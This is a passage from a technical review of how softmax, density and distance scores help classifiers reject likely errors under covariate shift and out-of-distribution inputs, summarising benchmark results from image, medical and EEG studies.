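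Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the smaller gains elsewhere to covariate shift, arguing that distance alone handles the resulting errors well. This explanation doesn't fit the Twitter results, where distance did worse than MSP. Another possibility is that fine-tuning packed the training texts' features more tightly than those of new texts. A classifier could then tell the two sets apart even if they came from the same source, and distance from the training data would be a poor guide to errors.

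### What differs between text and images?

The number of classes may explain part of the difference. With two classes, MSP, entropy and the logit margin all give the same ranking, because each depends only on the difference between the two logits. These scores therefore reduce the feature vector to a single number, leaving more information for a distance score to add. In the two text studies, excluding Amazon Reviews, the plain Mahalanobis score beat MSP in eight of nine comparisons on two-class tasks but in only three of nine on tasks with more classes. The image studies all had at least ten classes. The text datasets also differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

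Small training sets may also make the softmax less reliable. MRPC has 3,700 training examples, and Vazhentsev and colleagues used about 6,700 from SST-2, compared with 45,000 images in ShiftGuard. With fewer examples, the classifier may have little evidence for its confidence on more of the new inputs. But the word-labelling task also used a reduced training set, and distance scores did worse there.

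Errors on text may also be concentrated in particular parts of feature space. *GCUL* (2026) uses clusters of error-prone texts to train emotion classifiers with an extra class for ambiguous inputs. If such clusters are common, a text's location in feature space could predict errors better than its distance from the training data.

The methods also differ. The text studies used a full covariance matrix, and their hybrid combined ranks with weights chosen for rejection. ShiftGuard used a simpler distance and combined raw values in a regression that wasn't trained to rank errors. Gogulapati proposes testing full Mahalanobis and KNN scores under the same certification procedure, which would help show whether the simpler distance explains ShiftGuard's weaker results.

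## Do they improve rejection when known classes look different?

Density and distance scores usually don't improve rejection when known classes look different. Softmax scores ranked errors better than DDU's density did on corrupted images, and better than the Mahalanobis score did on corrupted images, unseen subclasses and images from a new hospital. Density and distance respond to covariate shift, but a classifier still gets many shifted inputs right, and both scores are poor at picking out the ones it gets wrong. They are more promising when a shift leaves the classifier close to guessing, or when someone has altered the inputs to fool it.

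### Ranking errors on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues ran the most direct test of DDU. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption, they pooled the clean images with all five levels and measured how well each method's uncertainty ranked errors above correct predictions.

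The tests also covered semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel, on two datasets. Cityscapes-C contains street photographs with the same kinds of corruption. CARLA-C contains scenes from a driving simulator. Its training scenes are set at midday, and in its test scenes the sun gradually sinks below the horizon and the rain gets heavier.

The table gives error AUROC, averaged over five training runs:

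| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR density | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

DDU did much worse than softmax entropy on all four datasets. On the driving scenes it was below chance, so a misclassified pixel was slightly more likely to look familiar to DDU than a correctly classified one. MIR, which also uses feature density but trains the network to reconstruct its input, roughly matched softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C and did worse elsewhere. SNGP, which passes its distance information through the class probabilities, beat softmax entropy on three datasets and tied it on the driving scenes.

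Postels and colleagues also report a measure based on the lift curve. It sorts the predictions from most to least certain and compares the accuracy Aₖ of the first k with the overall accuracy a:

lift area = (1/N) · Σₖ (Aₖ / a) − 1

Dividing this by the lift area of a perfect ordering gives the relative lift area. It is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 on average for a random one, and negative for one worse than random.

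In the earlier example of ten inputs with errors in fifth and tenth place, the lift area is 0.132 and the best possible value is 0.211, so the relative lift area is 0.62. The normalised AURC of the same ordering is 0.38. These two measures always add to 1 because Aₖ is one minus the error rate Rₖ, and the overall accuracy cancels out of the ratio.

Relative lift area is the share of the possible improvement over random rejection that a method achieves. On CIFAR-10-C, it was 0.441 for DDU's density, 0.708 for softmax entropy, 0.766 for SNGP and 0.833 for the ensemble. On the driving scenes, it was −0.038 for DDU, which is slightly worse than rejecting pixels at random.

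Some of DDU's deficit may come from the set-up. Its network classified only 88.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the ResNet-50 in the original DDU experiments reached 94.9%. A weaker network probably makes more errors on ordinary ambiguous images, and density isn't designed to detect such images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet-50, so DDU's covariance matrices would also be singular.

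For segmentation, Postels and colleagues computed density on a coarse grid and interpolated it to individual pixels. This could hide errors along object edges, but MIR was computed the same way and still reached 0.744 on the driving scenes. DDU had also done better than softmax entropy on the ordinary photographs of Pascal VOC. Density may therefore be related to errors on familiar scenes but not when the light and weather change.

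### Detecting corruption and detecting errors

DDU succeeded at telling corrupted CIFAR-10-C images from clean ones with all four network designs that Mukhoti and colleagues tried. They counted every corrupted image as one to flag, while Postels and colleagues counted only those the classifier got wrong.

Networks misclassify corrupted images more often than clean ones, so a score that only detects corruption can still predict errors better than chance when clean and corrupted images are tested together. Suppose a network misclassifies 5 of 100 sharp images and 40 of 100 blurred ones, and a score ranks every blurred image as more suspect than every sharp one but orders the images within each group at random. The score's AUROC for detecting errors is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

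Density had this advantage in the pooled CIFAR-10-C test and still ranked errors worse than softmax entropy did.

Postels and colleagues explain the result by what the features contain. An image's location in feature space is related to whether the prediction is correct, but features also contain information unrelated to correctness. A density score indicates higher uncertainty for any unusual feature. Softmax entropy and SNGP respond to a change in the features only if it affects the class probabilities.

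Density was arguably never meant to rank errors on its own, since DDU checks it first and then uses the softmax entropy of the inputs that pass. Postels and colleagues tested only the density, so their results don't show how well the full method would reject errors.

The reply is fair, but the first step still lacks support on shifted data. That step helps only if low density finds errors that softmax entropy misses. An error AUROC of 0.673 doesn't settle this, because a weak score can still add information to a stronger one. On the driving scenes, however, correct pixels tended to have lower density than misclassified ones, so a density threshold would probably have discarded correct predictions before wrong ones.

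### New subclasses, cameras and hospitals

Artificial noise and blur are only one kind of covariate shift. Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare scores on a wider range of shifts, using six image datasets. One is subclass shift, where the test images belong to a known class but show a subtype that was missing from training. For example, a classifier trained to separate apes from bears might be tested on a new species of ape. FD-Shifts also includes corrupted images and images from new classes.

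The benchmark tests the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares its AURC with that of MSP, with both multiplied by 1,000. A value of 105 means that the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages, was 10.5%.

| Training set | Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | Familiar | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS | Unseen subclasses | 105 | 159 |
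| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | Unseen subclasses | 70 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 69 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 71 | 170 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 63 | 95 |

(BREEDS groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones, iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images for detecting cancer.)

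MSP did better on every familiar test set and under every covariate shift. On the unseen subclasses of BREEDS, for example, the average error rate among accepted images was about 50% higher with the Mahalanobis score than with MSP.

The comparison is less reliable for iWildCam and Camelyon17. In a separate experiment on familiar images, Jaeger and colleagues report MSP AURCs of 177 on iWildCam and 1.01 on Camelyon17, compared with 86 and 0.09 in the main benchmark. The higher values are close to the Mahalanobis score's 188 and 1.23. The two scores in the main benchmark may therefore come from differently trained classifiers, which would explain much of the gap. The two sets of MSP results agree for BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

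The order often reversed for new classes:

| Training set | New-class images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 456 | 470 |
| SVHN | Digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
| iWildCam | Species left out of training | 267 | 360 |

For these tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. This keeps the focus on new classes, but the tests therefore don't penalize a score for accepting the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. The Mahalanobis score's advantages here, mostly between 8% and 16%, are also smaller than its losses under subclass shift.

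The largest logit behaved similarly on convolutional networks. It reduced AURC from 321 to 270 when a CIFAR-100 network was given TinyImageNet images, but raised it from 175 to 188 on the unseen subclasses of BREEDS. Liang and colleagues, whose tests also included covariate shift, found that scores designed for OOD detection did poorly at selective classification.

FD-Shifts doesn't include KNN or DDU, and it tests only the plain Mahalanobis score, so the gap to MSP might be smaller with Mahalanobis++.

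### A rounding error that handicapped softmax

Jaeger and colleagues noticed the rounding problem described earlier when they considered storing logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space. The lower precision made MSP much worse at ranking errors, and returning to the usual 32 bits didn't fully solve the problem.

With two classes and a logit margin of m, the top probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

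At m = 20, the softmax probability is about two billionths below 1, and a 32-bit number rounds it to exactly 1, as it does for every margin above about 17. A prediction with a margin of 20 therefore gets the same score as one with a margin of 30, although under the softmax formula the first is about 22,000 times as likely to be wrong. With 64-bit numbers, such ties begin at a margin of about 37.

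The vision transformers were confident enough for this to affect many images:

| Dataset | Share rounded to 1 with 32 bits | MSP, 32 bits | MSP, 64 bits | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 3.48 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| BREEDS | 53% | 4.56 | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 14.95 | 14.23 | 21.4 |

The last three columns again give AURC multiplied by 1,000, on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score looks more than twice as good as MSP with 32-bit numbers but is clearly worse with 64-bit numbers. On BREEDS, the two scores are nearly equal with 32-bit numbers, but MSP is much better with 64-bit numbers. The convolutional networks were less confident, and changing the precision had a negligible effect on most of them. On CIFAR-10, their AURC was 5.62 with either precision.

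The main FD-Shifts results use 64-bit numbers to avoid these ties. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either doing this or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax. The logit margin also avoids the ties because it doesn't pass through the softmax.

### When softmax confidence misleads

Softmax scores become worse at detecting errors under shift, even with exact arithmetic. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The error AUROC of MSP fell from 0.920 on clean images to 0.835 across 19 kinds of corruption. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to a perfect selective classifier also grew under real shift, on Camelyon17 images from a different hospital system. Their classifiers began to assign high confidence to wrong answers.

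Noise caused the worst problems in Kalita and Singh's tests. On noisy images, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the logit margin had an error AUROC of only 0.753. Kalita and Singh compared the margin with scores based on whether the prediction and its confidence stay the same after a small change to the image. A score that used only slight blurring reached 0.878. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise.

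This gain was hard to use without knowing the shift in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to predict errors from both softmax confidence and the stability of the prediction. When the model was trained on labelled examples of the same noise, adding stability raised the AUROC for predicting errors by 0.13. When the training examples came only from other families of corruption, adding stability raised the AUROC by 0.002 on noise and lowered it by 0.046 on blurred images. Combining density with softmax scores could pose the same difficulty, because weights that suit one kind of shift may not suit another.

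Distance-based scores are more promising against adversarial images. Kalita and Singh altered CIFAR-10 images so that the networks would misclassify them, changing each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The networks made these wrong predictions with high confidence, so MSP ranked the altered images as safer than the originals (AUROC 0.105). The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.800.

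These figures measure detection of the altered images, but the networks also misclassified almost all of those images. On four of the networks, a similar attack succeeded 98% of the time. Rejecting by distance should therefore remove many errors that MSP would accept. However, the attack wasn't designed to evade the Mahalanobis score, and an attacker who knew about the score could probably do better. Kalita and Singh showed this for their own stability score. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.09 when the attack was also designed to keep predictions stable, although that attack succeeded only 6% of the time.

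Density may also help correct the predicted probabilities. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) studied networks that locate objects such as cars in three dimensions. When the sensor data were corrupted, ordinary calibration methods did little better than no calibration, while versions that also used feature density gave more accurate probabilities. The density versions also helped calibrate class predictions when a network trained on scenes from Boston was used in Singapore.

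These results concern calibration, so they don't show that the system would reject more errors. But a density-based correction can lower confidence more for one input than for another, and so change the order in which the system rejects them.

### Medical tests

Medical data are a practical test of covariate shift because the equipment often changes while the diagnoses stay the same. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks still outlined organs and lesions well in some scans from new sources. The networks also failed on several scans from familiar sources, especially in the kidney-tumour and Covid datasets, so knowing a scan's source was often not enough to find the failures.

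Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested this distinction on fetal ultrasound. Their main classifier identifies whether an image shows the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They applied eight uncertainty methods, including softmax entropy, DUQ and DDU, to this classifier and to networks trained on the same images for other tasks, such as recognising which scanner took the image.

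The test images came from another hospital and from African clinics with less advanced scanners. For almost every method, uncertainty from the scanner network detected both shifts best. But when Wong and colleagues used it to decide which images the main classifier should reject, accuracy on the accepted images was generally lower than when they used the main classifier's own uncertainty.

This is probably because a scanner network learns to recognise texture and noise, which reveal that an image came from different equipment but may not make the anatomy harder to identify. The experiment compares training tasks more than scores, so it doesn't show whether DDU is better or worse than softmax entropy on ultrasound. It does show that improving shift detection can make rejection worse even when the classifier stays the same.

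*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, August 2026) reports a more favourable result for density methods. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier to label two-second recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) as normal or abnormal, then simulated practical mistakes, such as swapped electrodes, a different filter or the wrong sampling rate.

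MSP was close to chance at detecting most of these changes. When recordings had twice the expected sampling rate, its OOD AUROC was 0.383, so the classifier tended to be more confident on the altered recordings. Predictions with higher MSP were still more often correct, except at the highest confidence values.

The best detector was Signal in the Noise (SITN), with an AUROC of 0.989. It trains a separate generative model to turn random noise into realistic EEG recordings, and doesn't use the classifier's features. It then runs the model backwards on each new recording and checks whether the result looks like ordinary random noise. Using the same model's density as the score gave an AUROC of only 0.143, because the altered recordings were smoother and the model assigned smooth signals a high density.

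Bomatter and Gouk set SITN's threshold to reject about 1% of familiar recordings. For MSP, they rejected a prediction if its calibrated probability of being correct was below 60%. They tested both rules on the original recordings, and on an equal mix of originals and copies with the wrong sampling rate:

| Rejection rule | Coverage, originals | Accuracy, originals | Coverage, mix | Accuracy, mix |
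|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Either MSP or SITN | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

SITN restored accuracy on the mix by rejecting nearly all the altered recordings. Rejecting them was worthwhile because the classifier was right on only about 54.5% of them, when guessing would give 50%. On the original recordings, SITN barely helped identify wrong predictions, although accuracy did drop among the most extreme 1%. MSP was much more informative there, so combining the two rules worked well.

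The results on the mix don't show that SITN ranks errors better than MSP, because the two rules rejected very different numbers of recordings. About 45% of the predictions that SITN rejected were wrong, compared with about 47% for MSP. MSP's share would probably fall if it also rejected half of the recordings, but only a comparison at equal coverage would show by how much.

Bomatter and Gouk also tried the Mahalanobis score on the classifier's features. It detected the wrong sampling rate somewhat better than MSP, with an AUROC of 0.654, and one change of reference electrode with an AUROC of 0.851. But for recordings filtered to remove slow brain waves, its AUROC was only 0.285. The filtered recordings were usually closer to the training data than the originals were, so a threshold on this distance would tend to reject the originals first.

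In a smaller experiment, the shift came from real differences between people. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on one person's recordings to tell whether that person was imagining moving their left or right hand, then tested it on eight other people. Accuracy was considerably lower for six of them than for the original person, but higher for the other two. SITN flagged all eight as unfamiliar. MSP ranked the two people with higher accuracy as the least suspect, but ranked the person with the lowest accuracy, which was below chance, as the third least suspect.

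## Do they improve rejection when some inputs belong to no known class?

Density-based and distance-based scores improve rejection when the system combines them with softmax confidence and the unknown classes look clearly different from the known ones. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding the Mahalanobis score to maximum softmax probability (MSP) lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve on ImageNet by 21% with far OOD data and 6% with near OOD data. On its own, the Mahalanobis score did worse than MSP in both tests.

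### Rejecting errors and unknown classes together

In the mixed task, called selective classification with OOD data (SCOD), some test inputs belong to known classes and others to classes the classifier has never seen. The system should accept the known-class inputs that it classifies correctly and reject everything else. Unlike the FD-Shifts tests where the Mahalanobis score often beat MSP on new classes, the mixed task includes the classifier's errors on images from known classes.

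Ordinary selective classifiers don't reliably reject inputs that belong to no known class. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) trained 16 kinds of selective classifier on 20 image datasets and tested them on images of random pixels, all of which should be rejected. The best method, an ensemble that used the entropy of its networks' outputs, accepted 22% of these images on average. When trained on one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the random images. None of the 16 methods used feature density or distance.

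A softmax classifier cannot answer "none of these", so MSP can rank inputs wrongly even when the network has learned its task perfectly. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, but the test images also include foxes. Among images like A, 50% show cats, 10% dogs and 40% foxes. Among images like B, 60% show cats, 35% dogs and 5% foxes. The classifier has learned only the ratio of cats to dogs, so it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 for A and 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.63 for B. MSP therefore ranks A as safer, although "cat" is right for only 50% of images like A, compared with 60% of images like B. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that in some cases no MSP threshold gives the best decisions.

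### The best rule adds a density ratio to the error probability

Let π be the share of test inputs from unknown classes, p_out(x) their density, and p_in(x) the density of known-class inputs. As in Chow's rule, an accepted error on a known class has a loss of 1 and rejecting a known-class input has a loss of c. Accepting an unknown-class input has a loss of L, and rejecting one costs nothing. At a given x, the two choices contribute these expected losses:

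accept: (1 − π) · p_in(x) · r(x) + π · p_out(x) · L

reject: (1 − π) · p_in(x) · c

The system should reject x when the first is larger. Dividing both by (1 − π) · p_in(x) gives the rule:

reject if r(x) + L · π/(1 − π) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the same rule with fixed weights in place of the share and the losses. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* gives a version that includes the share explicitly. If there are no unknown-class inputs, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule. If only unknown-class inputs matter, the rule reduces to a threshold on the density ratio, which is the best score for OOD detection.

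The share π is usually unknown. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid it by requiring the system to accept at least a share t of known-class inputs. Subject to that, it minimises (1 − α) times the error rate on accepted known-class inputs plus α times the share of unknown-class inputs accepted. The best score is then

s(x) = r(x) + (α · t / (1 − α)) · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9, however many unknown-class inputs arrive.

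### Where training density comes in

Nobody knows p_out(x) in advance. The simplest assumption is that it is flat, so that unknown-class inputs are equally likely everywhere in some large region. If p_out(x) is a constant u, the second term becomes

L · π/(1 − π) · u / p_in(x)

This is inversely proportional to the training density, so the rule should use density in addition to the error probability, not instead of it.

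Software usually returns the negative log density, as DDU does, but adding that number directly to an error probability would not follow the rule. Each increase of 1 in the negative log density multiplies the rule's second term by 2.7. The term is close to zero for ordinary inputs and then rises steeply.

The assumption can also be badly wrong. A distribution that is flat over pixel values isn't flat over a network's features, and unknown classes that resemble known ones tend to lie where the training density is high. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* gives an example in which three known classes lie along a line and the unknown inputs form a tight cluster at the centre of one of them. The training density there is near its maximum, so a density score would rank these unknown inputs among the safest.

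### How the share of unknown classes changes the decision

The earlier example of two classes on a line shows how the two terms interact. The class means are −2 and 2, and now unknown-class inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, so p_out(x) = 0.05. The loss from rejecting a known-class input is c = 0.1, and accepting an unknown-class input is as bad as any other error, so L = 1. The last three columns give the left side of the rule for three values of π:

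| x | Error probability | p_out/p_in | π = 0.1% | π = 1% | π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.50, reject | 0.51, reject | 0.60, reject |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.61 | 0.084, accept | 0.089, accept | 0.151, reject |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.001, accept | 0.003, accept | 0.028, accept |
| 5 | 0.000000002 | 22.6 | 0.023, accept | 0.23, reject | 2.5, reject |

At x = 5, the classifier is almost certain to be right if the input belongs to a known class. Rejecting the input makes sense only once the share of inputs from unknown classes, π, passes a threshold between 0.1% and 1%. Raising the penalty L has the same effect as raising π, so the decisions with π = 0.1% and L = 10 are the same as with π = 1% and L = 1.

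The input at x = 0.6 is a little ambiguous and a little unusual. When π = 10%, its two terms are 0.083 and 0.068. Each is below the threshold of 0.1, but their sum is 0.151, so the system should reject the input. A system that checked confidence and density separately against that threshold would accept it.

### Why a better OOD detector can do worse

Flagging misclassified images from known classes lowers a score's result on standard OOD tests but raises it on the mixed task. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) used this difference to explain why methods rank differently on the two tasks. Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well each score separated correct predictions from errors and from unknown-class images.

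The first two columns of the table give those AUROCs, the second averaged over nine OOD datasets. A combined AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by how common errors and unknown-class images are. The last three columns apply this to the classifier's error rate of 19%, for three shares of unknown-class images:

| Score | Errors | Unknown classes | Both, π = 5% | Both, π = 50% | Both, π = 90% |
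|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 0.842 | 0.905 | 0.919 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 | 0.832 | 0.905 | 0.921 |

Energy and ViM overtake MSP only when about 60% of all inputs come from unknown classes. Few deployed systems would receive such a high proportion, though OOD benchmarks often include one. A more accurate classifier would lower this percentage, because it would make fewer misclassifications that these scores fail to flag.

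The averages also hide large differences between OOD datasets. ViM's AUROC was higher than MSP's on textures (0.985 against 0.929) but lower on classes similar to the known ones (0.789 against 0.856). On iNaturalist, energy was better than MSP at OOD detection, but no better at separating unknown-class images from correctly classified ones (0.941 against 0.942). Its advantage at OOD detection came from ranking misclassified known-class images closer to correctly classified ones.

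### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed softmax information retaining combination (SIRC) to add information from the features without losing what the softmax reveals about errors. It combines a confidence score, such as MSP, with a second score S₂ that tends to be lower for OOD inputs. As a measure of suspicion, the version with MSP is

s(x) = (1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−b · (S₂ − a)))

The constants are a = m − 3d and b = 1/d, where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of S₂ on familiar data alone. For an input with an average S₂, the score is 1 − MSP multiplied by 1.05, so ordinary inputs keep almost the same order as under MSP. The multiplier rises to 2 when S₂ is three standard deviations below the mean, and to 21 at six. An image with an MSP of 0.95 therefore scores 0.05 if its S₂ is average and 1.05 if its S₂ is six standard deviations low. An image with an average S₂ and an MSP of 0.6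 scores 0.42, well below 1.05.

Xia and Bouganis tried two scores as S₂, the sum of the features' absolute values and the negative of the residual score, which measures reconstruction error. Combining MSP with the residual score raised the AUROC for unknown classes from 0.910 to 0.926 and lowered the AUROC for errors by less than 0.002. SIRC therefore starts to beat MSP on the combined measure when unknown-class images make up about 2.5% of the inputs, or even less.

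SIRC also limits the damage from a bad second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual score did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.381, but adding it to softmax entropy through SIRC lowered the AUROC only from 0.969 to 0.967. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, scored 0.944, compared with 0.975 for energy alone. On images of random noise, like those that many selective classifiers accept, combining entropy and the residual through SIRC reduced the share accepted from 52% to 5%, with the threshold set to keep 95% of correct predictions.

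Because SIRC multiplies its two terms, its score is 0 whenever MSP rounds to exactly 1, however unusual the features are. The rounding problem that affected MSP on vision transformers is therefore worse for SIRC.

### Sum or product?

Franc and colleagues point out that the best rule is a sum, which SIRC is not. Xia and Bouganis, however, found that a weighted sum of MSP and a raw feature score could detect more OOD inputs only by losing much of its ability to find errors. These results are compatible because the sum is best when its parts are the true error probability and the true density ratio, and a raw feature score is neither. SIRC's exponential makes the feature score behave more like a density ratio, with little effect on ordinary inputs and a large effect on extreme ones.

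Narasimhan and colleagues compared the two forms using the same residual score. Their plug-in rule puts MSP and an estimate of the density ratio into the best rule. They tested it on a ResNet-101 for ImageNet, with as many unknown-class images as familiar ones. Their version of the area under the risk-coverage curve counts an accepted unknown-class image as three times as bad as an accepted error, and lower is better:

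| Unknown-class images | MSP | SIRC | Plug-in sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The sum was best on five of the eight OOD datasets in the full comparison and worse than MSP on the other three. Narasimhan and colleagues say the feature scores detect OOD images poorly on those three. SIRC gained less but was never more than slightly worse than MSP. The sum gives a misleading feature score more influence than SIRC does, so it is the riskier choice when nobody knows what the unknown classes will look like.

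### Choosing the weight

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* proposes the double-score rule, which adds any error score to any OOD score:

s(x) = s_r(x) + μ · s_g(x)

The developer picks the weight μ and the threshold on validation data. One way is to set a minimum coverage of known-class inputs and a maximum share of unknown-class inputs accepted, then minimise the error rate on the accepted known-class inputs within those limits.

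The example with three classes on a line shows why both parts matter. The targets were to accept at least 70% of known-class inputs and at most 20% of unknown-class ones. The exact error probability couldn't meet them. The exact density ratio did, with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted known-class inputs, and the best sum reduced this to 13.3%.

On real images the gains were smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, MSP had an OOD AUROC of 0.871 and KNN had 0.896. At 80% coverage of CIFAR-10, their error rates were 0.676% and 0.665%. Summing the two scores gave the same AUROC as KNN and an error rate of 0.652%, or about two fewer errors than MSP per 8,000 accepted images. Adding ViM to MSP didn't reduce MSP's error rate, and using ViM alone nearly doubled it.

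Choosing μ this way requires examples of unknown-class inputs. Franc and colleagues prove that some information about these inputs is necessary. The same training data are compatible with different distributions of unknown-class inputs, which require different decisions, so no algorithm that uses only the training data can come close to the best rule in every case. Methods such as DDU and KNN avoid this limitation only by assuming something about where unknown-class inputs lie.

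One source of information is the stream of unlabelled inputs that a deployed system receives. Both Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues train a second classifier to tell these inputs from training inputs, which gives an estimate of the ratio q(x) between the two densities. The stream also contains known-class inputs, so the estimate needs a correction:

p_out(x)/p_in(x) = (q(x) − (1 − π)) / π

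If 10% of the stream comes from unknown classes and an input is 1.9 times as common in the stream as in the training data, the ratio of its density under the unknown classes to its density under the known classes is (1.9 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 10. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate π, the fraction of the stream from unknown classes, by averaging the stream-to-training density ratio q(x) over inputs that certainly belong to known classes, where it should equal 1 − π.

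The learned ratio works well when the stream and the test set contain the same unknown classes. In tests on CIFAR-100, where 10% of the stream was OOD images from the same dataset as the OOD test images, the rule with the learned ratio was the best of 11 methods on five of seven OOD datasets. On textures, it reduced the area from 0.402 for MSP to 0.218. When the OOD images in the stream differed from those in the test set, it was best in only three of ten comparisons, and rules using the simpler feature scores were best in the other seven.

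### Do two scores beat one?

Li, Sha and colleagues ran the broadest test of this question in March 2026. They kept the two scores separate, each with its own threshold, and accepted an input only if it passed both. Two measures summarise the results on a mix of familiar and OOD images:

precision = (correct predictions accepted) / (all inputs accepted)

recall = (correct predictions accepted) / (all familiar images)

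DS-F1 (DS for "double scoring") is the highest harmonic mean of precision and recall that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC is the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each coverage of the familiar images, averaged over all coverages.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer, DeiT-B, for ImageNet. The table gives AURC for single scores and DS-AURC for pairs of scores, both multiplied by 1,000. The share of OOD images differs between columns, so values are comparable only within a column.

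| Scores used | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| KNN | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
| SIRC | 199 | 355 | 245 | 102 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| MSP and KNN | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |
| MSP and ViM | 198 | 321 | 232 | 82 |

The Mahalanobis score alone did worse than MSP in every column, and KNN alone did better in only one. Both helped when paired with MSP, mostly on far data, but the Mahalanobis score added almost nothing to MSP on CIFAR-100 with near data. SIRC, which here combined MSP with the sum of absolute feature values, did slightly better than MSP on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet.

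Two thresholds can't do worse than one on these measures, because one of them can be set low enough to pass every input, which is the same as using the other score alone. The measures also use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. Therefore, only the size of a gain is informative.

On ImageNet with far out-of-distribution data, adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP lowered DS-AURC by 21% but barely changed DS-F1, which rose from 0.791 to 0.793. AURC gives most weight to the inputs a system accepts first, so the Mahalanobis score probably helps mainly by removing unknown-class images that MSP ranks as very safe. A system that has to answer most inputs would gain much less than one that answers only the safest.

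Li, Sha and colleagues also chose thresholds in advance, in one experiment with MSP and ReAct, a logit-based OOD score. They set the thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested them with handwritten digits as the OOD data:

| Scores used | F1, thresholds set in advance | F1, best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| ReAct | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.260 | 0.319 |

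The pair still outperformed the better single score by a small margin, 0.011. Choosing thresholds on the wrong OOD data worsened the pair's result by 0.059, about five times that margin.

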